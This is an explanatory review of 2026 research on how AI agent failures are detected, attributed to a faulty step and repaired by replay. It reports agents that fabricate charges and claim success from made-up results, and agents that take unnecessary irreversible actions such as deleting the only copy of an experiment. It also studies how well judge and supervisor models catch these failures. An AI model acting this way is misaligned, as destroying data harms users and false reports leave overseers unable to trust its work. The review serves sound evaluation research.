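The best evidence on agents that operate programs through a screen comes from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 619 failed runs by six models on long office and personal tasks, most of which involved several applications. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and made up the charges. The invented figures ended up in a saved memo and a draft post 50 steps later, so correcting the post alone would have left the memo wrong. Across all runs, errors stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps.

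The researchers returned each model to points after its own mistake and let it continue. GPT 5.5 noticed a problem in 38% of these attempts and completed the task in 22%, while Claude Opus 4.8 noticed a problem in 33% and completed the task in 24%. Agents that work through a screen therefore often miss their mistakes, unlike the agents in Rahman and colleagues' terminal runs, but both groups usually fail to recover. The two groups' recovery rates are not directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues started only from runs that had already failed.

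They then repeated the attempts with hints. For the three strongest models together, a warning that an earlier step was wrong raised the recovery rate from 18% to 24%. When the hint also gave the step, the application and the type of error, the rate rose to 37%. Knowing the error's location was especially useful for planning errors. No model recovered from a planning error without help, even when it took over immediately after the mistake.

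Most attempts failed even when the agent was told where the error was. In tasks that had moved on to another application, agents returned to the source of the error in 93% of runs with this hint, compared with 33% without it. But only about one in ten of the runs that got there ended in success, with or without the hint. Finding a mistake and repairing it are therefore separate problems. Bang and colleagues similarly found that their agents rarely restored an earlier state on their own, but succeeded more than ten times as often when given that state as an explicit goal.

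Hu and colleagues' harness kept only the 20 most recent screenshots, so it may also have removed the evidence of the mistake. No model recovered once the mistake was 25 steps back, which fits the idea that the models needed to see the original screen. But the samples for the strongest models were small. Claude Opus 4.8's 18% recovery rate at 20 steps matches two successes in eleven attempts, so the drop to zero could be chance.

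### Damage in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues also searched all the logs, including those of solved runs, for possible unsafe actions and used a language model to assess each one in context. It identified 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. It classified all of them as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent did not acknowledge any risk.

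In one of these runs, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark counted the task as solved because it checked only the project. Of roughly 1,150 solved runs, 3 or 14 (at most about 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two judges classified the actions. A team that looks only at test results would miss all of them.

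Reading the step labels would not have been enough either, because they judge only progress on the task. More than half of the unsafe actions (54%) occurred at steps the annotators had marked as correct. Deleting the folder, for example, was unsafe but freed up space for the build.

An agent's final report is also weak evidence of success. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success based on results it had made up. The agent usually began doing this only after the run was beyond recovery, so the false report resulted from the failure and did not cause it.

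### Finding the first mistake automatically

Reading thousands of long logs by hand is slow, so Rahman and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. Six models read the runs in TRAVERSE and named the first mistake, or answered that there was none. The first three columns of figures show the share of flawed runs in which a model named exactly the labelled step. The last two show its F1 score for telling flawed runs from correct ones, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that contain a mistake) with recall (the share of flawed runs that the model flags).

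| Judge | Exact step, software | Exact step, terminal | Exact step, science | F1, software | F1, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 30% | 58% | 65% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12% | 32% | 50% | 64% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 25% | 39% | 43% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 32% | 63% | 70% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 28% | 37% | 65% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 23% | 53% | 65% | 82% |
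| Flagging every run | – | – | – | 68% | 86% |

No judge found the exact step in more than a third of the software or terminal runs. They did better on the science runs, which are much shorter. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the labelled step in 49% of software runs, which may be close enough for an engineer who then reads that part of the log. The human annotators did not always agree on the exact step.

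Rahman and colleagues conclude that telling whether a run contains a mistake is much easier than locating it. The last row of the table makes this less convincing. It shows the F1 score for a program that flags every run, calculated from the number of flawed runs in each set. On software tasks that program would score 68%, more than five of the six judges. Scores are higher on terminal tasks largely because three quarters of those runs contain a mistake. The judges are more useful than this comparison suggests, because F1 doesn't count the correct runs they clear, but they still make many errors. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of flawed runs, but 39% of the runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed 68% of flawed runs.

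Catching a failure while the agent is still working is even harder. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of each run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the lost runs. Giving it the task's main requirements raised the share caught to 29%. It flagged fewer than one failure in ten before the run was lost.

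Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model called Scout, with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. They first trained it on written analyses that matched the human labels, then on the same runs with a reward for correct verdicts. Because most steps are correct, the reward had to discourage the model from approving every step. For flawed runs, the researchers used the product *R*c × *R*i, where *R*c is the share of correct steps that the model recognises and *R*i the share of wrong ones. A model that approved every step would score zero on this measure, but 0.5 if the two shares were averaged. They also added a smaller reward for the right verdict on the whole run.

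On 258 runs held back from training, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models, but it had the advantage of having learned from labels made the same way as the test labels. A second test avoids this problem by using the benchmarks' own measure of success. Scout read several runs of each task and picked the one it judged most likely to be correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%, or seven or eight more tasks out of 89. When Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the runs instead, the rate was 84.3%. Scout's gain on software repairs was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%.

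Picking the best of several runs, like averaging several answers, does not suit irreversible actions. It also relies on Scout's verdict on each run as a whole. The higher success rates therefore show that a small trained model can choose better runs, but they are not direct evidence that it can identify the step an engineer needs to fix.

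## Naming the faulty step from the record

Researchers call the search for the step that caused a failure *failure attribution*. A method takes the log of a failed run and outputs one step, and often the agent responsible. Many of the logs come from teams of agents that take turns, each with its own instructions and tools. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the method identifies the same step that annotators labelled as faulty. Agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

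High agent accuracy is easier to achieve than high step accuracy. A team may have only four or five agents, while a run may have dozens of steps, so a guess at the agent is more likely to be right. Step accuracy also gives no credit for near misses, so naming the step just before the labelled one scores the same as naming one 50 steps away.

### One run with three decisive steps

Both scores depend on the label, and benchmarks choose it by different rules. Suppose a team of agents has to refund a customer who has returned a kettle:

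1. The coordinator asks the order agent for the price of the returned item.
2. The order agent opens the order, which lists a kettle at £40 and a toaster at £60, and reports £60.
3. The coordinator drafts a refund of £60.
4. The checking agent, whose job is to compare the draft with the order, approves it.
5. The payment agent sends £60, which the company cannot get back.
6. The coordinator reports that the refund is complete.

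The most common rule is to label the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. A step is a decisive error if the run succeeds when that step's action is replaced with a correct one, everything before it is left unchanged, and the run continues from there. The earliest decisive error gets the label. In the refund example, a correct approval check at step 4 would also have made the run succeed, but step 2 gets the label because it came first.

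A second rule picks the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In the kettle run that is step 5, because any agent could still have noticed the mistake until the money left. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this rule as a formula for their benchmark, TraceElephant, in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, but their explanation of it amounts to a third rule. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching an error, they attribute the failure to the step where that agent misses it, which is step 4 in the kettle run.

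The formula and the explanation differ here because the payment agent could still have refused. Since models sample their outputs, a run can usually still avoid failure until an agent does something irreversible. If a run only answers a question, a literal reading of the formula would therefore often select the last step. In two of TraceElephant's three systems, the labelled steps cluster near the start, so the annotators must have used a looser reading.

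Each rule suggests a different repair: changing how the order agent reads orders if the fault is at step 2, improving the check if it is at step 4, or limiting what the payment agent can send without approval if it is at step 5. Three investigators using different rules could agree on everything that happened and still each name a different step and agent.

Researchers who test on the same labels sometimes define the decisive step differently. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) both use the benchmark Who&When Pro, but *CoEvo-RSI* describes the decisive step as the one where failure becomes unrecoverable, while *DeFA* uses the earliest correctable error. *DCFA* (2026) notes that other benchmarks label the mistakes that set off a cascade, or every error in the run. A score on one benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on another.

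Some failures have no single decisive step. If the payment agent had also used the wrong customer's account, correcting the amount alone would not have fixed the refund. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would have prevented the failure. These cases may be common, since Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. In other cases no agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 failed tool-use runs and set 12 aside because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

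### From 14% to about half

The field began with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Who&When benchmark. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs, and Wang and colleagues took most of their sample from these. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled the team of agents automatically. The other 58, known as the hand-crafted set, come from Magentic-One, whose designers chose a fixed team with a coordinator. People labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in every run.

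Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to language models in several ways. Models were better at naming the faulty agent when they read the whole log at once, because they could compare all the agents' behaviour, but better at naming the faulty step when they read one step at a time and stopped once they flagged a step as the mistake. The best method in 2025 named the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

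Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on the same benchmark in October 2026. Runs by the automatically assembled teams average 9 steps, and runs by the hand-crafted teams average 29.

| Model | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
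| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 65% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 57% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 62% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 67% | 82% |

These models do far better than chance. When Jin and colleagues picked steps at random, they were right in 16% of short runs and 6% of long ones. All five models also did worse on long runs, where engineers most need help.

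The ranking of the models is much less certain. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark. If so, the weakest model was right on 7 of the 28 long runs (25%) and the strongest on 11 (39%). With so few runs, the weakest model's score is compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 43%, and the strongest model's with about 24% to 58%.

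Zheng and colleagues also studied the activations of seven small open models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Activations are lists of numbers that a model computes for every token as it reads a log. The researchers took the activations at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to score the labelled faulty steps higher than the rest. On new runs, they took the step with the highest score as the probe's prediction.

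The probes located the faulty step more accurately than the models did when asked. On short runs, the probes were right 37% to 48% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for the best way of asking each model. On long runs, the probes were right 18% to 29% of the time, or in five to eight of 28 runs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have the information but fail to express it, and call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

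This comparison favours the probes, because they learned from the benchmark's labels and the models answering questions did not. A probe can pick up any pattern that correlates with the labels, such as where faulty steps usually occur in these runs. A fairer comparison would be between the probes and a simple word-counting program trained on the same labels.

Another of their experiments provides somewhat better evidence. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine how much weight each earlier token gets. The researchers used labelled runs to find up to five heads that usually gave the faulty step the most weight. They then used a vote among these heads to pick a step in each new run, and pushed the model's output towards that step. On short runs this raised Qwen 7B's accuracy from 14% to 30%. Choosing a few existing heads leaves less room to fit quirks in the labels than training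 a probe does, though some of the heads may favour positions where faulty steps usually occur.

### Answers that no agent wrote

Another problem with the scores on long runs is that in some Magentic-One runs, the surrounding script wrote the final answer after the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinator. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 logs for this crash and found it in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%) and in none of the others. The script supplied the final answer in 25 of those 26 runs.

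The benchmark's annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs, usually the web-browsing agent. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but under the benchmark's rule, a step is decisive only if correcting it would have led to success, and the crash might have happened anyway. The benchmark also has no label for the harness, so a method that correctly identified the script as the source of the answer would score zero.

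About 13 of the 28 long test runs ended in this crash, if those runs are typical of the hand-crafted set. Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks mark such runs and that evaluations report them separately from agents' errors. The same applies to a company that counts its agents' failures. The crash count comes from a text search, so it does not depend on the language model that made the study's other annotations.

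### What a log has to contain

Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote but not the input it received. If the kettle run's log had this gap, an investigator would see the order agent report £60 without knowing why. The agent might have misread a complete order, or the tool might have returned a page that listed only the toaster. An engineer would have to repair the agent in the first case and the tool in the second. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures from such logs.

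They built TraceElephant to measure the effect of the missing information. It has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent. A small program between the agents and the model recorded every request and reply, so the researchers did not have to change the agents themselves. The logs contain:

- for the run, the task, each agent's instructions and tools, and the design and code of the system;
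- for each step, its position, the agent that acted, the complete input it received and the output it produced;
- for each tool call, the tool's name, the arguments, the result and whether the call succeeded.

A language model that could search these logs named the right step in 30% of runs and the right agent in 66%, compared with 17% and 54% when it had only the agents' outputs. The agents' inputs mattered most. Removing only these lowered step accuracy to 19%, while removing only the information about the run as a whole lowered it to 23%.

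Seven out of ten answers were still wrong with a full log, even though the model was given the correct answer to the task or told whether the code had passed its tests. An engineer may not have this information, and without it step accuracy fell to 26%. Early mistakes were also harder to find. In Magentic-One runs, the methods found 52% of decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% in the first third, where most of them occurred. An early planning mistake may look reasonable until it causes a later failure.

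The content-filter crashes show that a log should also record errors from the model provider and mark any text the harness produced itself.

### Following a wrong value through the run

After the order agent reported £60, the wrong amount appeared in almost every later step. A method that checks each step separately may mark all of them as faulty. Deng and colleagues designed DeFA to identify steps that only passed on an earlier mistake.

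DeFA first uses a language model to draw a graph of the run. Each step is a point, and an arrow connects two steps if the later one used something from the earlier one, such as an instruction, a tool result or a number. The model then marks steps that may conflict with the task. It traces each of these back to its sources and forward to see whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the problem. Finally, it compares the remaining candidates by assessing whether the agent could have acted correctly at each one and whether this would have prevented the failure. If the log is long, DeFA divides it into segments and reads each in full alongside summaries of the others.

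In one run from the Who&When benchmark, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The retrieved ranking had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the agent at step 16 counted *Wonder Woman 1984* instead of *Demon Slayer*. Tracing the answer back from step 19 shows that the retrieved data were right and that the error entered at step 16, which is also the step labelled as faulty in the benchmark.

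With each of three language models, DeFA had the highest exact-step accuracy of the eight methods tested. The table gives the results with one of these models, GLM-5.2, on all of Who&When. ErrorProbe, the next most accurate method with GLM-5.2, works backwards from visible symptoms.

| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 18% | 47% | 69% |
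| ErrorProbe | 44% | 52% | 65% |
| DeFA | 53% | 57% | 72% |

DeFA names the exact faulty step almost three times as often as a model that reads the whole log at once, but its advantage nearly disappears when any answer within three steps of the labelled one counts as correct. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, reading the whole log at once scored higher than DeFA on this looser measure, by 73% to 69%. Models that read the whole log at once often named a step next to the labelled one, perhaps because they miscounted the steps.

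The wider margin is very lenient on this benchmark, however. About two thirds of the runs average nine steps, and in a nine-step run, guessing the fifth step would be within three steps of any label from the second to the eighth. The exact scores therefore better measure how well DeFA distinguishes a cause from its consequences. The gain is smaller for an engineer who will read that part of the log anyway.

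Deng and colleagues also measured whether the diagnoses were useful, which does not require a label. They added them to Trace2Skill, a system that turns logs into written lessons for later tasks, and accuracy on those tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points over the system's normal version. *AgenTracer* reports gains of 4.8% to 14.2% from feeding a small trained model's diagnoses back to existing teams of agents. A lesson can help without naming the exact step, so these gains are better evidence that attribution helps improve agents than that any particular diagnosis is correct.

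### Errors that researchers inserted

People disagree about where a natural failure began, so some researchers create failures whose origin they know. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) starts from successful runs. The researchers replay a run exactly up to some step, insert an error there and let the agents continue. They built 12,326 failed runs this way, from 26 benchmarks covering text, images and video. The inserted step fits the most common rule for naming the faulty step by design, because the run succeeded with the original output at that point.

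Methods score much higher on these runs. DeFA named the right step in 80% of 300 text runs, compared with 53% on Who&When. Jin and colleagues trained a small program on a language model's activations and reached 91% on Who&When Pro, but only 33% on the hand-crafted runs of Who&When, partly because the program had learned from other Who&When Pro runs but not from Who&When. *CoEvo-RSI* left out the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods got nearly all of them right.

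Better labels could account for some of this improvement, but inserted errors may also be easier to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this with programs that could not understand the run. One counted the words in each step's written reasoning, scored each step separately and picked the one with the highest score. It never compared the contents of two steps, so it could not detect a claim that contradicted an earlier result. It still found the faulty step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95% of 3,276 runs of the agent system smolagents. These two systems account for more than half of the benchmark's text runs.

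An even simpler shortcut finds the faulty step in ALFAgent's runs. The benchmark's researchers inserted an error by adding an instruction to the agent's input at one step, and the log contains no written reasoning after that step. Picking the last step with written reasoning was right in 310 of 311 runs. For agents that analyse video, always picking the final step was right in 63% of runs, while GPT-4.1 was right in 60%.

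In ALFAgent, the reasoning stops at the error, which gives language models a shortcut to the faulty step. Xu and Gao tested whether models use this shortcut by adding plausible reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the benchmark, had scored just under 60% and fell by 4 and 9 percentage points, respectively. Small Qwen models trained on the benchmark's labels had scored almost 100%. The 8-billion-parameter model fell by 31 to 36 points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell by 98 to 99, so almost all of the smaller model's apparent skill had depended on where the reasoning stopped.

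The same weakness appeared on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural failures. A word-counting program and GPT-4.1 each found the faulty step in 82 of 163 runs. The program found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. Only 55 of the failures were natural. All the failures in coding tasks were inserted, so part of the difference may come from the type of task. Even so, a team choosing an attribution tool should test it on failures its own agents have produced.

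Scores for naming faulty agents can also mislead. On the benchmark Aegis, where several agents can be at fault, Xu and Gao scored a program that blamed every agent in every run. The program got 49% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 got 50%. When they counted only completely correct answers, the program got 1.5% and GPT-4.1 got 21%.

### Whether the labels or the models are to blame

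People have to label the faulty steps in natural failures, and experts often disagree about which steps those are. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three people with at least five years' experience in AI to annotate 289 failed runs of Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Each expert spent about half an hour on a long run and marked every step that had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16%, and only one expert marked 56%. Two experts could disagree in up to about 60% of cases.

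In and colleagues attribute this to different views of how the task should have been done. If an agent writes code before searching the web, an expert who expected the search first will call that step a mistake, while another may accept it. They argue that a failure can have several valid attributions, and named their benchmark MP-Bench, for "multi-perspective".

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions. The experts could mark any number of steps, and the researchers deliberately didn't tell them which perspective to take. In the kettle run, one expert might mark only the misread order and another only the failed check. Studies with narrower questions found better agreement. TraceElephant's annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 on the faulty step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people who sorted failures on a software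 benchmark into broad categories reached a kappa of 0.93.

Some labels may also be wrong under any definition of the faulty step. Wang and colleagues compared fault origins with the labelled steps in 88 Who&When runs. The origin came earlier in 37 runs, which the different definitions can explain, but later in 11. The researchers checked those 11 by hand and found that in most, the agents had repaired the labelled error and a different error had caused the failure.

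A stronger claim, made by In and colleagues, is that models' poor results stem "not from insufficient model capability" but from benchmarks that allow only one answer. To support this, they asked each model three times which step was at fault and ranked the steps by how often the model named them. They compared this ranking with the experts' using a score called nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives the most weight to the top places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, scoring 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings.

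Flaws in the benchmarks partly explain the poor results. Who&When leaves out the inputs that agents received, nearly half of its long runs ended in a crash, and it accepts only one answer per run, so some reasonable answers count as errors. Models without special training did well on ALFAgent's 30-step runs, where the label is undisputed, though the errors inserted there may have been unusually obvious.

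But the new scores don't show that the models are good at attribution. The new measure is less strict, and 0.44 is still far from a perfect ranking. That score would be easier to interpret alongside the score of one expert judged against the other two.

The best evidence against the claim comes from Chen and colleagues, whose logs include the inputs that Who&When leaves out. If their annotators' alpha of 0.64 was calculated by counting any difference in the chosen step as a disagreement, two annotators working independently named the same step at least 64% of the time. The best automated method, which could also rerun parts of a failed run, matched the final label in only 33% of runs. Rahman and colleagues' judges had similar difficulty naming the exact first mistake. Ambiguity limits how high any method can score, but the models still score well below the agreement between human annotators.

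Engineers can still use these methods to decide where to start reading. Rankings were better when In and colleagues combined one verdict from each of three different models rather than three verdicts from the same model, with scores of up to 0.50 on long runs. On TraceElephant's CaptainAgent runs, Jin and colleagues' program put the labelled step first in 36% of runs and among its top five in 78%, although five steps are a large part of some of these runs. An engineer can check five steps quickly, but a company that disciplines a supplier or compensates a customer based on the first answer would be relying on a method that is usually wrong.

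## Changing one step and running the agent again

To say that a step caused a failure is to claim that the run would have gone differently if the agent had acted differently at that step. For example, the customer might have received the right refund if the order agent had reported £40 for the kettle. Someone reading the log can only reason about whether this is true, but an engineer can test it by replaying the run. The engineer restores the agent and its environment to the moment before the step, substitutes a different action, and lets the agent continue.

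A single run from the changed step is weak evidence of whether the correction worked, because the agent samples its outputs. The agent may fail after a good correction for an unrelated reason, or succeed on a second try without any correction. The effect of a correction is the chance of success with the corrected step minus the chance of success with the original step repeated. Estimating both chances takes many runs from the same point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, an engineer needs about 93 runs with each version of the step.

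### What a second try achieves

Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, measured how much the placebo matters. They took 50 failed and 50 successful runs from each of seven combinations of agent system and task set, and restored them to steps that contained a small error. They then either repeated the original step, as a placebo, or replaced it with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In failed runs of MetaGPT, a team of agents with the roles of a software company, repeating the step led to success 1% of the time, and correcting it led to success 47% of the time. In failed runs of MathChat on the maths problems of GSMPlus, the figures were 42% and 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the success rates after correction were similar, the corrections would have looked about equally effective in both systems without the placebo.

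Most earlier studies lack this comparison. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edited the plans and messages of failed runs and repaired 49% of those on GSMPlus, using AG2, the framework that MathChat belongs to. Rerunning the agent without edits might account for much of that, although the two studies used different runs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same run, so a successful edit does not show that the edited step was the only cause of the failure.

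*AgenTracer* used replay to label faulty steps. It corrected each step in turn from the start of the run, let the agents continue once after each correction, and labelled the first step whose correction led to success. This rule favours early steps because a restart can succeed by chance. If that happens 10% of the time, the search has a 65% chance of stopping at one of the first ten steps even if all ten are harmless. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) held a step responsible if any of three replacements led to success. In three of its four task sets, it predicted the outcome instead of executing the rest of the run, and those sets supplied 354 of its 555 repairs.

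Running the whole task again is easier, but the result is harder to interpret. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, retried 536 failed runs up to three times each without giving any advice, and 6.9% succeeded. One of the successful runs had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never found the data and guessed 30% from general patterns, which the evaluator accepted. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed, even at temperature zero.

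### Redrawing a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a run as a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier variables and on chance. At each step the agent's model receives an input, draws an action at random and gets a result from a tool. A function then scores the outcome. An investigator can force a particular action, change a tool result, edit the history or swap the agent's model. The basic operation is to redraw the action from the same model with the same input, then let the agent continue many times and count the bad outcomes.

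Suppose that in the kettle run the order agent misreads such an order 30% of the time, the checking agent misses a wrong amount 30% of the time, and the other agents always do as expected. Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it:

| Step redrawn | Chance of a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| 1. Request for the price | 9% |
| 2. Reading of the order | 9% |
| 3. Draft of the refund | 30% |
| 4. Check | 30% |
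| 5. Payment | 100% |

Redrawing the request at step 1 helps as much as redrawing the misreading, even though the request contained no error, because the order agent then reads the order again. The size of the effect therefore doesn't reliably show which step caused the failure. Shah picks the latest step at which redrawing still clearly changes the outcome and calls it the point of commitment. In the kettle run, this is the check, which was the last chance to avoid the failure, although the mistake occurred at step 2.

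The increases between rows are more informative. If the errors are taken in the order they happened, the order agent's misreading raises the chance of a wrong refund by 21 percentage points, from 9% to 30%, and the checking agent's mistaken approval of the draft raises it by another 70, to 100%.

### Two faults and one failure

This division depends on the order in which the investigator considers the steps. Starting with the missed check would give the missed check 21 points and the misreading 70. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages over all orders, so each fault gets 45.5 points. Shah calculates it by keeping different sets of steps as they were in the failed run, redrawing the rest, and measuring the chance of failure for each set. In a small artificial model with these probabilities, the method estimated 44 and 45 points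 for the two faults and about zero for a harmless third step.

Now suppose that the payment agent has also chosen the wrong customer's account, and leave the check aside. Correcting the amount alone sends £40 to the wrong person. Correcting the account alone sends £60 to the right one. The run fails either way, so a test that changes one step at a time finds that neither fault had any effect, although no run can succeed while either remains. If each fault recurs 30% of the time when redrawn, the two cases compare as follows:

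| | Misreading and missed check | Wrong amount and wrong account |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure with both steps redrawn | 9% | 51% |
| With only one of them redrawn | 30% | 100% |
| With neither redrawn | 100% | 100% |
| Effect of redrawing one alone | 70 points | 0 points |
| Shapley share of each fault | 45.5 points | 24.5 points |

In the second case, whichever fault comes first in the order raises the chance of failure from 51% to 100%, and the other adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each fault 24.5 percentage points. If the corrections always worked, each would get 50.

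*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams with duplicate agents, where removing one agent changes nothing because its copy still does the work. Independent faults were also common in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

The Shapley value corrects the false verdict that neither fault mattered. But an engineer also needs to know that repairing either fault would usually save the first run, while the second needs both repairs. This is visible in the failure rates in the upper rows, but not in the equal shares. The number of possible sets also doubles with each added step, so Shah estimates the shares from a limited number of random orders. The method's accuracy on real agents is unknown, because Shah checked it only against artificial models with known answers.

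### ReplayRCA

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to test how well models diagnose failures. An agent uses 15 tools to operate a simulated back office for an online shop, with customers, orders, refunds, stock and internal documents. The tasks involve compensating customers for late deliveries, handling product recalls and recording damaged stock. They contain traps such as an outdated policy, two customers with the same name, or a memo that changes the delivery dates. The hardest level adds images with QR codes and handwriting. A program compares the final records with the correct ones, down to the cent.

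The simulation is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same state. To restore a run, the software repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original. A diagnosing model receives the full log of a failed run and is told that the run failed but not why. It then selects one step to change and a replacement action. The software executes that action, and the original agent continues alone. Most free text in the replacement is deleted or shortened so that the diagnosing model cannot pass instructions to the agent.

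The score for replacing the original action *a*ₜ at step *t* with *a*′ is

causal repair = (1/*k*) Σ *Y*(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*(*t*, *a*ₜ)

where *Y* is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and each sum covers *k* = 5 continuations. In one run of 44 steps, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. Thirteen models diagnosed it:

| Replacement | Models | Success with replacement | Success with original | Causal repair |
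|---|---|---|---|---|
| New email, step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| New email, step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up an order, step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up another order, step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Larger refund, step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The larger refund prevented successes that the agent would have achieved without help. The placebo also varies from step to step. When the original action was repeated at step 42, the agent still had to write a new email, which may explain why three of those continuations succeeded. With so few continuations, if the two actions were equally good, even a result of five against one would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The averages over many runs are much more reliable than the result for any single run.

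#### The failures and the scores

Canale and Soulis wanted failures that an agent would repeat. They kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and if replaying its own first irreversible action led to success in at most one of five continuations. This left 62 systematic failures, averaging 66 steps.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order is not a reliable ranking. Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to +47.4 when it could reason for longer, and the other Claude models also ran below their maximum settings. Repeating the original action at a random step led to success 28% of the time. Without this placebo, those successes would have been credited to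 the diagnosis.

Five of the failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation. Runs with several kinds of wrong result were generally hard to repair with one action. When the final records showed three or more kinds of wrong result, the average repair was 13 points, compared with 74 when the agent had left out a refund and an email. When models chose to replace the final step, they succeeded 90% of the time, mostly because the agent had omitted one last action.

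When an agent fails by leaving out an action, it is hard to identify a step that caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed customer-service runs on τ-bench. After each change the agent made to the database, they tested whether the correct actions could still produce the required result. Only 66 runs (11%) contained a change that made that result impossible. In the others, the agent stopped or passed the task to a person, so there was nothing to undo, but an extra action could still have completed the task.

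Canale and Soulis also compared causal repair with a score based on labels, where the label was the step the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra matched the label most often but ranked eighth in causal repair. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.43. This is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems, because causal repair rankings from two random halves of the failures had an average correlation of 0.47.

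### Supervising a run as it happens

In the second track of ReplayRCA, a supervising model follows a run without knowing how it will end. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock change or declaration that the task is complete, the supervisor can let the action proceed or replace it. The supervisor can intervene only once per run. The researchers mixed the 62 failures with 25 successful runs and deducted 5 points for every intervention.

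The table gives the effects before that charge, next to the same models' scores when they diagnosed the complete logs.

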